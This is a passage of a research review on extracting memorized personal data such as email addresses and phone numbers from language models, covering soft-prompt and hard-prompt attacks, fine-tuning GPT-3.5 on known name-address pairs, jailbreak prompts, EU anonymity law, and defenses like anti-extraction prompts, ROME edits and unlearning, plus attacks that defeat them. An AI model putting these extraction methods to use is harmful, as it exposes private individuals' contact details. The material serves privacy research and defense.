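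A soft prompt trained with one question format also worked with others. Prompts trained with the format that imitates an email header averaged 5.0% when used with a plain sentence, compared with 3.8% for prompts trained on that sentence.

### Repeated and adaptive querying

Nakka and colleagues made 164 queries about each person by combining 41 starting points with four question formats. At least one reply contained the correct address for 21.7% of people, compared with 8.1% for the best single query. Unoptimized attacks improved about as much with repeated queries. Prompts with lists of examples found the correct address for 23.4% of people with 440 queries, and prompts with borrowed records, the method of *PII-Compass*, did so for 26.0% with 256. The attacks can't be strictly ranked because they used different numbers of queries.

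They also tried an adaptive attack, which has three steps:

1. The attacker trains a soft prompt on the known people and queries the model about everyone else.
2. The attacker checks the answers, for example by sending an email, and adds the correct ones to the training set.
3. The attacker trains a new soft prompt on the larger set and repeats the process.

The average rate was between 4.0% and 7.3% at the start, depending on the question format, and rose to between 8.3% and 10.5% over ten rounds. Most of the increase came in the first five rounds.

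The added records may not have caused this. The rates seem to count everyone whose details have been recovered so far, so each new round also gives the attacker another attempt. Ten soft prompts trained on the original 64 people, each from a different starting point, might have done as well. Nakka and colleagues did not report that comparison.

Optimization helped least when the attacker already had the text that came before the target's address. Prompting with that text alone recovered 21.5% of the addresses with greedy decoding, and adding the best soft prompt raised this to 22.7%, or about four more people's addresses.

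Optimizing the prompt mattered less once the model had recently trained on the emails. After two passes of fine-tuning on Enron messages, GPT-J gave the correct address for up to 26.6% of people when asked one plain question, and for 31.2% with the best soft prompt. Plain questions recovered 58.1% of the addresses with 256 queries, while soft prompts recovered 53.6% with 164 queries.

### Whether the records teach the format or elicit memory

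A soft prompt trained on 64 names and email addresses could encode the fact that addresses often consist of an initial and a surname. The prompt could then help the model guess addresses instead of recalling them.

Nakka and colleagues reduced one form of this problem by allowing only one person per email domain. The records used to train a soft prompt then don't contain the target's domain, so the prompt can't reveal it. Only a few targets can have addresses at large public email providers, so producing a completely correct address usually requires information about where that person had an account.

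The researchers also replaced the training records with invented ones. In one version, they changed the names but kept the real domains, and in the other they changed both. The success rate fell sharply in both versions, and with invented names at real domains, the soft prompt did no better than a plain question. This suggests that the soft prompt needed to learn more than the format of an address, because otherwise invented records should have worked nearly as well as real ones.

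This favors the memory explanation. Optimizing a prompt on real pairs can reduce the loss by making the model recall them, but with invented pairs there is nothing to recall, so optimization can only train the prompt to make the model construct plausible addresses. Lists of examples, by contrast, worked almost as well with invented names as long as the domains were real, which suggests that they helped mainly by indicating what kind of data to continue.

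The test has a weakness. Invented addresses may follow fewer patterns than real ones, so a soft prompt trained on them could have failed because it learned too narrow a format.

A model can also produce an email address by combining memorized facts with a common format. For example, it may have memorized where a person worked but not their email address, and a soft prompt that encodes the usual format could help it complete the address. Researchers could measure this by counting how often the soft prompt corrects a wrong domain and how often it corrects only the part before the @ sign.

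Phone numbers provide a cleaner test because their digits don't depend on the owner's name. *PII-Scope* tested 436 people, with these results for models that had not been fine-tuned:

| Prompt | Queries | GPT-J, best single query | GPT-J, at least once | Pythia 6.9B, best single query | Pythia 6.9B, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 256 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Other people's numbers as examples | 440 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
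| Soft prompt | 164 | 1.6% | 4.1% | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| Another person's record | 768 | 1.6% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 15.6% |
| The target's own preceding text | 256 | 4.1% | 11.7% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

On both models, the soft prompt recovered more than twice as many numbers as the examples did, with fewer than half the queries. Both attacks use the same knowledge about other people, so this comparison is the best evidence that optimization can elicit a memorized detail. The counts are small, though. The best single soft prompt recovered seven people's numbers from GPT-J, compared with one for the plain question.

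Coworkers who share an office number could inflate these results. Nakka and colleagues separated people at the same company when testing email addresses, but they chose the phone targets at random and describe no such step for them. Shared numbers might also explain why another person's record worked better on Pythia than the target's own preceding text.

Neither ProPILE nor *PII-Scope* tested a trained soft prompt on people who were not in the model's training data. This control is especially important for email addresses, because Luo and colleagues found that one multilingual model produced unseen addresses about as often as seen ones.

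### Private Investigator collects details from anyone

In *Private Investigator*, Keum, Shin and colleagues (2025) optimized hard prompts instead of soft ones. They optimized the prompts to make a model reveal as many different email addresses, phone numbers and names as possible, rather than the details of chosen people.

The attacker can't see the target model's weights or its fine-tuning data, so it searches for prompts on a surrogate, a model whose training data it knows:

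1. The program tries every token in the surrogate's vocabulary as a one-token prompt and generates 200 texts from each.
2. It counts the personal details in those texts that also appear in the surrogate's training data, keeps the best 1% of tokens, and tests each of these with 2,000 more texts.
3. It takes the best token first. It then adds tokens whose hidden vectors differ most from those already chosen, so that the prompts lead to different kinds of text, until it has 20.

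With GPT-Neo's vocabulary, the first step alone requires about 10 million texts. The attacker then sends the 20 prompts to the target model in 100 batches of 2,000 texts. Before batch $N$, the program gives each prompt $x$ a score and uses the one with the highest:

$$S_N(x) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_x}} - c \cdot \text{perplexity}_x$$

Here $n_x$ is the number of times the program has used the prompt, and the second term is the average perplexity of the details it has produced, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The first term favors prompts that the program has rarely tried, and the second favors those whose output looks memorized. The constant $c$ was 4.

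Keum and colleagues fine-tuned four models on Enron emails and on a World Wide Web Consortium mailing list. They compared their attack with three versions of the untargeted attack by Carlini and colleagues and with the empty prompt used by Lukas and colleagues. Each attack generated 200,000 texts.

The abstract puts the attack's largest leads over existing ones at 1,254 for email addresses, 634 for phone numbers and 5,087 for names. All three figures come from Phi-2 fine-tuned on Enron, and each is a lead over the weakest of the four baselines. Against the strongest one, the leads are 347, 449 and 1,605. For the Enron models, the better of the two versions of the attack compares with the strongest baseline as follows:

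| Target model | Email addresses, optimized | Email addresses, best baseline | Phone numbers, optimized | Phone numbers, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2,475 | 2,427 | 1,441 | 1,407 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 2,513 | 2,477 | 2,008 | 1,946 |
| OpenELM | 5,294 | 5,568 | 2,433 | 2,366 |
| Phi-2 | 6,079 | 5,732 | 2,954 | 2,505 |

Apart from the 18% gain in phone numbers on Phi-2, the differences range from a loss of 5% to a gain of 6%, and some of these may be due to chance. On GPT-Neo, prompts from two different surrogates each found about 600 email addresses that the other set missed, so a lead of 36 addresses is weak evidence of a real difference.

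The prompts themselves may not be responsible for that lead. When the program used all 20 prompts equally often, it found 2,415 email addresses in GPT-Neo. The best baseline, which started from the model's ordinary start-of-text token, found 2,477. The attack beat that baseline only when the scoring rule chose which prompts to use.

Lengthening the prompt from one token to three lowered the number of email addresses extracted from the Enron model from 2,471 to 2,310. Keum and colleagues suggest that longer prompts give clearer cues for particular details but lead to a narrower range of texts. That makes them worse for collecting details in bulk, though perhaps better for finding a chosen person's details.

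The search did find something that carries over from the surrogate to the target model. Keum and colleagues computed the average difference between the target model's hidden vectors for its most and least productive one-token prompts. Tokens chosen on the surrogate lay further in the direction of this difference than tokens in general.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites later work in which Marchyok and colleagues found universal directions of this kind, which increase leakage when an attacker amplifies them inside the model. This attack changes the model's internal computation, so the attacker needs more access than typing a prompt requires.

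Other recent attacks improve the examples or the ranking and train no soft prompt. *Effective PII Extraction from LLMs through Augmented Few-Shot Learning* (Cheng, Meng and colleagues, 2025) improves the use of examples in the prompt. *R.R* (2025), short for "Recollect and Rank", targets documents with the personal details blacked out. It collects candidates from the model's output with software that recognizes personal details, then ranks them. It needs only query access to the model.

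Prompting with the plain opening of a document is also still useful, even when more elaborate prompts are available. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studied models fine-tuned for tasks such as medical classification, where personal details appeared only in the inputs. Prompting with the true preceding text gave an approximate lower bound on what more sophisticated prompts could extract.

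### Personal details compared with long passages

Optimized prompts raise extraction rates by fewer percentage points for personal details than for other training text. The shared prompt of Ozdayi and colleagues added 9.3 points on unseen passages in GPT-Neo 1.3B. A typical soft prompt in *PII-Scope* added about 3 points for email addresses, and the best one added 1.4 points for phone numbers in GPT-J.

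Part of the difference comes from what the models have memorized. The GPT-Neo benchmark consists of passages that a model can reproduce when given enough of the preceding text, but the Enron targets were not selected that way. GPT-J produced only 21.5% of the email addresses even when given the text that preceded them. A plain question produced 3.9%, and the typical soft prompt closed about a fifth of the gap between those two rates. On the benchmark, long prefixes bring the exact-match rate above 90%, and the soft prompt's gain of 9.3 points also closes about a fifth of the gap to that rate.

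On long passages, a soft prompt with beam search did about 10 points better than beam search alone, but soft prompts had no clear advantage over the best unoptimized attack on email addresses. The best soft prompt recovered 8.4% of the addresses, compared with 8.1% for a list of examples and 8.8% for another person's record, a difference of one or two people in either direction. A bare name, unlike a long prefix, doesn't indicate what kind of document the model is continuing, but a few lines of ordinary text can provide most of that context. The soft prompt clearly outperformed the examples only on phone numbers, and even there it recovered fewer than 5% of the targets' numbers on GPT-J after 164 queries.

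## Named people in a deployed model, and the legal test

Users of a closed model such as GPT-4 can't train a soft prompt on it, because they can't feed it vectors or compute its gradients. They can still write text prompts, reuse prompts optimized on an open model, or pay the provider to fine-tune a copy on their own examples. These options matter in European privacy law, where a model's legal status depends partly on how easily someone could extract personal data from it.

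### Text prompts and prompts moved from open models

Extracting training text is harder from chatbots than from GPT-Neo and GPT-J for two reasons. The chat software wraps the user's words in a conversation format, so the model doesn't just continue them, and developers train the model to refuse requests for private information. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers prompted two OpenAI models with random snippets of Wikipedia and searched the output for 50-token strings that also appear in a 9-terabyte collection of web text. A version of GPT-3.5 without chat training produced about 40 times as much of this text as the chat version.

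They also found a text prompt that got around GPT-3.5's chat training by giving the model a repetitive task, which it kept doing until it drifted into unrelated text. About 9.5% of 15,309 such outputs contained what looked like a phone number or email address. The attacker could not choose whose details came out. OpenAI has since blocked the prompt.

Experiments on open models give little reason to expect that an optimized prompt will recover personal details from a different, closed model. Converting ProPILE's soft prompt to text removed nearly all of its benefit, and the prompts that Keum and colleagues designed to transfer between models mostly did little better than the best plain baseline.

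Prompts found with GCG can transfer between chatbots, but they are designed to overcome refusals. A model that stops refusing may still lack the answer, or may invent one. In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for people's email addresses using existing jailbreak prompts, which have the same purpose. The model supplied an address 83.4% of the time, and none was correct.

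### Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on known addresses

OpenAI opened a fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. A customer uploads examples, OpenAI adjusts the model's weights to fit them, and the customer can then query the new version without seeing the weights. Chen and colleagues used the service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on ten names from the Enron emails, each paired with the correct address, and then asked the new version for the addresses of 1,000 other people. They chose the Enron emails because earlier research suggested that OpenAI had trained the model on them.

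| Attack on GPT-3.5 | Replies with an address | Share of addresses that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompt | 83.4% | 0% |
| Jailbreak prompt with five known pairs | 99.2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 known pairs | 100% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 known pairs | 100% | 65.8% |

The same team tried the method on journalists. In *How Strangers Got My Email Address From ChatGPT's Model* (New York Times, December 2023), White described receiving an email from one of the researchers, who had obtained White's address from GPT-3.5. The researchers had fine-tuned the model on a short list of verified names and email addresses of Times employees, after which it returned addresses for more than 30 employees. According to the full text, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024), 80% of the work addresses were correct. Many of the personal addresses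 were wrong, some by only a few characters, but the article doesn't give an exact error rate for them.

OpenAI told the newspaper that safe fine-tuning was very important to it, and that it trains its models to reject requests for private information even when that information is available online. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI acknowledged their findings.

### How much of the result was recall

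The 69.9% probably includes many guesses, because many work addresses in the Enron emails follow a format based on the owner's name. Chen and colleagues warn that this may inflate their results, and they tested its effect on GPT-2 XL, which they had trained on the Enron emails and then on Wikipedia articles. After fine-tuning on 30 known pairs, the model gave the correct address for 35.19% of all people tested, but for only 3.71% of those with addresses outside Enron. If the two tests are comparable, the model got about half of Enron's own addresses right. Chen and colleagues give no separate figure for outside addresses on GPT-3.5.

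The known pairs can also teach the model which domain to guess. When all the examples used Yahoo addresses, nearly 90% of the model's answers did too. The work addresses of the Times employees raise the same problem, since people at one company usually share a domain and often a format.

Guessing doesn't fully explain the results. Without fine-tuning on known pairs, GPT-2 XL got only 0.19% of the outside addresses right, and the attack raised that rate about 20-fold. The result for Llama 2 7B is harder to interpret. After fine-tuning on 100 Enron pairs, it answered almost every question with an address, but none was correct. Chen and colleagues suggest that Meta had removed the Enron emails from its training data. But if a hundred examples were enough to teach the pattern, Llama should have guessed some addresses correctly even without those emails. Either GPT-3.5 was recalling memorized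 addresses, or the fine-tuning taught Llama very little about the format.

In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a control that the GPT-3.5 experiment lacked. They attacked six small open models without using any known pairs of names and addresses. Each model generated addresses for a list of names, and the program fine-tuned it on the most probable ones. On GPT-2 Medium, the number of correct addresses rose from 42 to 63 out of 100. As the control, they applied the same weight changes to a copy of the model that had not been trained on those 100 addresses. It got 13 right both before and after the change.

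The result suggests that about 13 of the addresses were guessable and that the improvement depended on earlier exposure. It doesn't show what the second copy would have learned if Li and colleagues had run the whole attack on it from the start. The attack became much weaker when they paired names with answers at random, so recovery seems to have depended partly on a recognizable pattern. They left closed fine-tuning services for future work.

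### Fine-tuning compared with a soft prompt

Fine-tuning on known pairs is similar to training a soft prompt on them, because in both cases the attacker uses some people's details to elicit those of others. Genuine examples seem to matter for both methods. Nakka and colleagues' soft prompts worked much worse when trained on invented records. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-2 on pairs it had already learned restored its earlier internal representations better than fine-tuning on unfamiliar pairs or random strings.

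Fine-tuning differs from a soft prompt mainly in that it changes the weights, so it can weaken the chat training that a soft prompt has to work around. Fine-tuning also suits an outside attacker better, because the provider computes the gradients.

Chen and colleagues listed known pairs in ordinary prompts but did not test a soft prompt. On GPT-2 Large, the best of these prompts recovered 0.40% of the outside addresses, while fine-tuning on 20 pairs recovered 2.13%. The two methods had performed about equally well before the model's additional training on Wikipedia, so fine-tuning seems to help most when later training has made the addresses harder to recover.

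### Restoring text completion in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned chat models for a more general purpose, using 1,000 examples to teach each model to continue a given text instead of answering it. One set came from ordinary documents in the Pile, and the other was memorized text they had already extracted from GPT-3.5. The table shows how much of each model's output consisted of 50-token strings found in their web collection, excluding strings from the fine-tuning examples.

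| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary documents | After memorized text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The base version of Llama 2 70B, without chat training, scored 4.11%, so fine-tuning restored only part of what chat training had suppressed in that model.

The fine-tuned models also allowed targeted extraction. Given the opening of a passage that GPT-3.5 was known to have memorized, the fine-tuned model reproduced the exact next 50 tokens more than 75% of the time. For excerpts from published books, which may or may not have been in OpenAI's training data, it did so about 4% of the time.

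Personal details were rare in the output. GPT-3.5 produced four phone numbers or email addresses and GPT-4 produced two, all after fine-tuning on memorized text. Nasr and colleagues did not ask about named people, so their study doesn't test the Janus result directly. But it shows that fine-tuning can restore verbatim recall in closed models, including recall of long passages, which can't be explained by guessing the usual format of an address. Nasr and colleagues expected this attack to be harder to block than the repetitive task because blocking it would require significant changes to fine-tuning services.

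### Tests on newer models

Fine-tuning still worked in 2026, when Liu and colleagues used it to extract long stretches of books from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No one appears to have published a repeat of the Janus experiment on named people's contact details with a newer closed model, so the success rate on current models is unknown. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) studies a different situation, where a company has fine-tuned a model on its users' conversations and the attacker can see the model's output probabilities.

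In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) used only prompts to test eight newer models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Grok-3, on 50 attributes of named people. For 303 ordinary EU residents, GPT-4o was right at least 60% of the time on 11 of the attributes, including gender, hair color and languages spoken.

This is weak evidence of memorization because a name often suggests a person's gender and language, and some of the prompts contained the first two letters of the correct answer. "Bl", for example, rules out most eye colors. Staufer and Morehouse mixed these prompts with others that had random opening letters, and compared the answers with those for an unnamed person. This reduces the problem but may not remove it. Phone numbers were among the five attributes that GPT-4o got right least often, even for 100 famous people.

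### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, does not cover anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) helps national authorities apply the law consistently. In December 2024, at the Irish authority's request, the EDPB explained when a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that such models are not always anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case.

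A model designed to answer questions with personal data from its training set can't be anonymous. For other models, two likelihoods must both be "insignificant" for every person whose data the developer used:

- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods
- the likelihood that someone would obtain the data through queries, intentionally or not

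Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. The EDPB lists factors including the training data and method, how the developer releases the model, what extra information an attacker would need, the time and money needed to get it, and the available technology. The threshold of an insignificant likelihood comes from earlier judgments of the EU's Court of Justice.

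This standard requires the likelihood to be insignificant for each person, so a low average success rate isn't enough to meet it. If an attack recovers 1% of phone numbers, the model may still pose a substantial risk to the people in that 1%, especially if their numbers appeared many times in the training data.

The developer has to document its claim of anonymity. Testing with something like ProPILE could form part of the evidence, but the EDPB cautions that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tested. Its open-ended list of example attacks includes regurgitation, membership inference and reconstruction, but doesn't mention soft prompts or fine-tuning on known pairs. The EDPB's opinion cites *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study of chat models.

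*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) applies similar reasoning to individual facts. The paper counts a learned link between a person, a property and a value as personal data if it concerns an identifiable person and someone could access it by reasonably likely means, even if the fact doesn't appear in the weights as readable text.

### Whether white-box attacks count

For a model with public weights, the means reasonably likely to be used to extract personal data almost certainly include optimized prompts. The EDPB tells authorities to consider direct access to the model as well as queries, and its definition of extraction includes deducing personal data from the model with little or no use of a query interface. It also notes that an unknown number of people can use unknown methods on a public model. These people could easily train a soft prompt, since Ozdayi and colleagues needed less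 than an hour on eight GPUs. The attacker also needs known examples, but those in the Enron experiments came from a public collection.

Outsiders don't have a closed model's weights, but the developer does, and the test covers the developer's own means. Authorities should also consider that the model might be disclosed unintentionally. They may accept less testing for a model that only employees can use than for a public one. How much white-box attacks matter for a closed model therefore depends on who has access and how well the developer protects the weights.

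A public fine-tuning service gives outsiders some of the benefits of white-box access at little cost. Nasr and colleagues spent $3 on fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and $30 on GPT-4. The attacker's main difficulty is finding genuine pairs, and ten were enough in the Janus experiment. Since any customer can use the service, it would be hard to argue that such an attack is not reasonably likely.

A successful white-box attack should count against a model only if it reveals something the attacker did not already know. A soft prompt fitted to a known text does not do this. Whether a correct answer was recalled or guessed may matter less in law than in research, because the EDPB recognizes that personal data extracted from a model can be inaccurate or statistically inferred.

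For GPT-J, including white-box attacks may not change the outcome of the legal test. Ordinary prompts containing another person's record extracted more phone numbers than soft prompts, although they took more queries. White-box attacks matter more for chat models that reveal little when asked directly. The EDPB notes that controls on a model's output can reduce what queries reveal without reducing the risk from direct access to the model.

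## Defenses tested against optimized prompts

Two of the papers that trained shared soft prompts also tested a defense. Ozdayi and colleagues put a learned vector in front of every user's input, while *CoSPED* changes the model's weights. Neither paper reports retraining an attack to get around the defense.

### A soft prompt that discourages recall

An extraction prompt lowers the model's loss on the true suffixes. For their defense, Ozdayi and colleagues chose a threshold $\theta$ slightly above the model's usual training loss and trained a prompt to bring the loss up to it:

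$$v \leftarrow \begin{cases} v + \eta\,\nabla_v L & \text{if } L < \theta \\ v - \eta\,\nabla_v L & \text{if } L > \theta \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the prompt, $L$ the loss on the true suffixes and $\eta$ the step size. Each step makes the true suffixes less probable when the loss is below the threshold and more probable when it is above, which keeps the loss from growing without limit. Training stops once the average loss over a full pass reaches the threshold.

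The company running the model then adds the prompt to every input it receives through its interface. A prompt of one vector worked at least as well as longer prompts.

| Model | Threshold | Exact-match rate | Perplexity on unseen Pile text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | No defense | 16.9% | 15.7 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 1.25 | 3.1% | 16.6 |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 1.75 | 0.1% | 19.7 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | No defense | 45.0% | 9.2 |
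| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.5 | 10.8% | 9.8 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 0.75 | 2.2% | 10.3 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 1 | 1.0% | 10.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | No defense | 1.9% | 17.2 |

At a threshold of 1, extraction from GPT-Neo 1.3B fell by 97.7% and perplexity rose by 16.9%. The defended model reproduced fewer suffixes than GPT-2 1.5B, which never trained on the Pile, but predicted Pile text much better. Predicting Pile text better than GPT-2 is an easy test for GPT-Neo, because it had trained on this kind of text.

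In the defense, a single vector lowered the exact-match rate by 44 points, whereas the attack used a hundred vectors and raised it by only 9.3 points. Preventing an exact match is easier than producing one because a single wrong token anywhere in the suffix prevents it. The exact-match rate therefore doesn't show how much of each passage the model still reproduced.

The threshold alone guarantees little. A loss of 1 corresponds to a typical token probability of 37%. If every correct token had that probability and every alternative had less, greedy decoding would still reproduce the whole suffix.

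Ozdayi and colleagues measured the defense only with greedy decoding from 50-token prefixes. A user could also draw many samples or supply a longer prefix.

Anyone who has the weights can leave the vector out, so the defense protects a model only while its operator controls the input. Ozdayi and colleagues did not test it against their own white-box attack for this reason.

### Editing out the first token

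An attacker can't skip a defense that changes the model's weights unless an unedited copy is available. *CoSPED* makes such a change by adapting rank-one model editing (ROME), a method for changing one fact in a model. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), ROME finds the middle layers that retrieve the fact and adds a matrix to the weights of one of them. The matrix is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

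Suppose the layer multiplies an incoming vector $k_*$ by the weight matrix $W$, and the editor wants the result to be $v_*$. The change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}C^{-1}}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

where $C$ summarizes the vectors that the layer normally receives. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and leaves $v_* - Wk_*$, so the edited layer outputs exactly $v_*$. Vectors unlike $k_*$ pass through almost unchanged.

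ROME normally changes a one-word answer, but a benchmark suffix has 50 tokens. Yang, Fok and Thing therefore use it only to make the first token of the suffix less likely. In their example, "Living without an aim is like sailing without a compass", the edit makes "sailing" less likely after "like". They expect the model to fail to reproduce the rest of the passage once it gets the first token wrong.

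They tested the edited GPT-Neo 1.3B on 1,000 prefixes with two soft prompts:

| Tokens that must be correct | *CoSPED* before | *CoSPED* after | *Ethicist* before | *Ethicist* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 | 85.2% | 1.6% | 84.2% | 1.5% |
| First 10 | 78.2% | 0.5% | 78.1% | 0.4% |
| First 25 | 70.5% | 0.1% | 70.4% | 0.1% |
| All 50 | 63.9% | 0% | 61.2% | 0% |

The abstract reports a 1.6% extraction rate after the defense, which is the five-token figure. The exact-match rate for whole suffixes fell to zero.

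The edit also lowered the model's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 27.7% to 26.0%, and raised its perplexity from 42.7 to 43.6. The model lost about one in 16 of its correct answers, which *CoSPED* describes as minimal degradation. A longer round of editing cut accuracy to 12.5% and raised perplexity to 95.6, so Yang, Fok and Thing stopped early, when perplexity on the training text had risen from about 5.65 to 6.

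Another of their measures, which they define as the change in how often the model generates the targeted output, is hard to reconcile with the main result. They report −0.04 for the chosen edit and treat a value near zero as a sign of success. But if the edit had suppressed the first token in nearly every passage, the value should have been strongly negative.

### Whether the rest of the passage survives

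A defense that blocks only the first token may leave the other 49 in the model's weights. An attacker who knows one more word of the passage can add it to the prefix. Otherwise, the attacker can try each of the ten most probable first tokens and continue from there, which takes ten times the computation. *CoSPED* doesn't report testing the defense against either attack.

Its results suggest that the edit affects more than the first token. Before the edit, 83% of the suffixes that were correct after five tokens were still correct after 25. After the edit, 16 suffixes were correct after five tokens, and only one of them was still correct after 25. Either the edit also disrupts later tokens, or those 16 began with common phrases that the model could produce without having the passage memorized.

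*CoSPED* also doesn't specify which passages Yang, Fok and Thing edited. If they edited the 1,000 test passages, the operator has to list every text that needs protection. If they edited others, the effect spread to texts they hadn't targeted, which would make the edit less selective than they claim.

The paper also does not state whether the soft prompts were retrained on the edited model. The attack assumes white-box access, so a real attacker could retrain them. A suppressed first token would have a high loss, and the smoothing loss used in both attacks gives extra weight to high-loss tokens. If the test used prompts trained before the edit, the zero result shows only that the edit breaks those prompts.

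The closest published test used other removal methods. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* applied three of them to passages that GPT-Neo 125M had memorized, then tried about 1,000 variations of each 50-token prompt. Some added up to 20 tokens of the continuation, some dropped the opening words, and others replaced a word with a similar one. For two of the methods, the share of passages with a full 50-token match rose from 22% to 56%. The third, which disables selected neurons, resisted the variations better but often made the model repeat itself.

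These were ordinary prompts, and the 56% counts the best result across all variations, so an attacker without the text wouldn't know which output to trust. The result still shows that blocking recall from one prompt can leave the passage accessible from another.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) asked a model for the name of an invented author it was supposed to have forgotten, and provided the opening words of the answer up to the name. The model still gave the right name, with a leakage score of about 0.9 throughout the removal process. The removal had mainly suppressed the standard opening of the answer.

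Editing a model to delete a fact can reveal which subject was edited. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, assume an attacker who has the weights from before and after an edit. In the formula above, multiplying $\Delta W$ by $C$ cancels $C^{-1}$, so every row of the result is a multiple of $k_*$. The attacker computes the corresponding vector for each name on a list of candidates and picks the closest match. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, this identified over 99% of the edited subjects. The attacker can then prompt the original model for the deleted fact.

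The attack needs a candidate list that includes the right names. Sun and colleagues also propose a defense that adds decoys to the edit. They did not test edits to the first token of a passage. Editing comes too late for a model such as GPT-Neo, because its original weights are public and an attacker can use those instead.

### Recovering deleted facts

*CoSPED* cites *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) as evidence that ROME can reduce leakage, but that paper mainly found that ROME often fails to delete a fact. Patil, Hase and Bansal removed single facts from GPT-J and counted an attack as successful if the answer was among 20 guesses.

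The white-box attack multiplies the hidden vector at each intermediate layer by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into token scores, and takes the highest-scoring tokens as guesses. A deleted answer often ranks highly in the middle layers and then disappears before the output. The attack recovered 38% of the deleted facts, and a single guess was enough for 18%. The black-box attack only rephrased the question and sampled several answers, and it recovered 29%.

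Some of these successes may be guesses. If the answer is a European country, 20 guesses cover nearly half the possibilities. Patil and colleagues tested only facts that the model had learned, so they did not measure how often the attacks would find an answer the model had never learned.

The best defense spread probability evenly over the vocabulary in both the intermediate layers and the output. It lowered the white-box attacks' success rate to 2.4%, but rephrasing the question still worked 28% of the time. Training the edit on rephrased questions blocked only those exact wordings.

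None of these attacks optimizes a prompt. A soft prompt might do better, since optimization could find wording or vectors that let an answer in the middle layers reach the output.

### Optimized vectors on unlearned models

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain texts, without retraining it from scratch. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) attacked such models with trainable input vectors. Their main target was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books.

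They optimized the vectors to make the model begin its response with an affirmative phrase that did not contain the answer. For another dataset, this phrase was always "Sure, the answer is". The optimization did not use the answers, so it could not directly encode them in the vectors. This makes the test more informative than fitting a prompt to the answer.

| Model and method | Share of 55 questions answered correctly |
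|---|---|
| Original model, one attempt | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, one attempt | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, 100 random samples | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, optimized vectors, final layer only | 25.5% |
| Unlearned model, optimized vectors, several layers | 30.9% |
| Optimized vectors and random sampling together | 38.2% |

The optimized attack recovered almost as many answers as the original model answered correctly, but the attack got credit for a question if any of many replies was right, while the original model had one attempt. Sampling at a high temperature without optimization did nearly as well as the best optimized attack and slightly better than the version that used only the model's normal output. The difference between 27.8% and 30.9% is about two questions.

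The vectors also helped with new questions. With a prompt trained on a quarter of the questions, the model answered 28.6% of the others. Using 20 vectors instead of one lowered the success rate. If the vectors worked by storing answers, one would expect more of them to raise it.

On TOFU, a collection of questions about invented authors, Schwinn and colleagues measured the word overlap between the replies and the true answers. The score rose from 0.26–0.28 with ordinary questions to 0.49–0.54 with optimized vectors, and reached 0.52 on questions not used for training. Word overlap is weaker evidence than correct facts, since an answer that repeats the question can share many words with the true one. Schwinn and colleagues also didn't attack a model that had never seen the invented authors.

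### Retained knowledge or help from the prompt

In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a control in which they fitted vectors to the TOFU answers on the original models, which had not been trained on TOFU. These models needed no more vectors than the ones trained on it. The same was true of models treated with one of seven unlearning methods. Each of these needed between 3.1 and 3.4 vectors on average, so the attack couldn't distinguish successful unlearning from no unlearning.

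Chen and colleagues object to using the fitted vectors as evidence, but this doesn't mean that unlearning works. In a chat format, the Harry Potter model output all the supposedly forgotten information in response to hand-written paraphrases.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, extend the objection to hard prompts. An earlier team had optimized a 100-token prompt on fewer than ten examples, and it raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 multiple-choice questions about biology. Feng and colleagues compare the information in the correct answers with the capacity of the prompt:

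$$1{,}300 \times \log_2 4 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}, \qquad 100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

The prompt could therefore hold the answers, but that doesn't show that it did. An optimizer given fewer than ten questions has almost no information about the answers to the rest.

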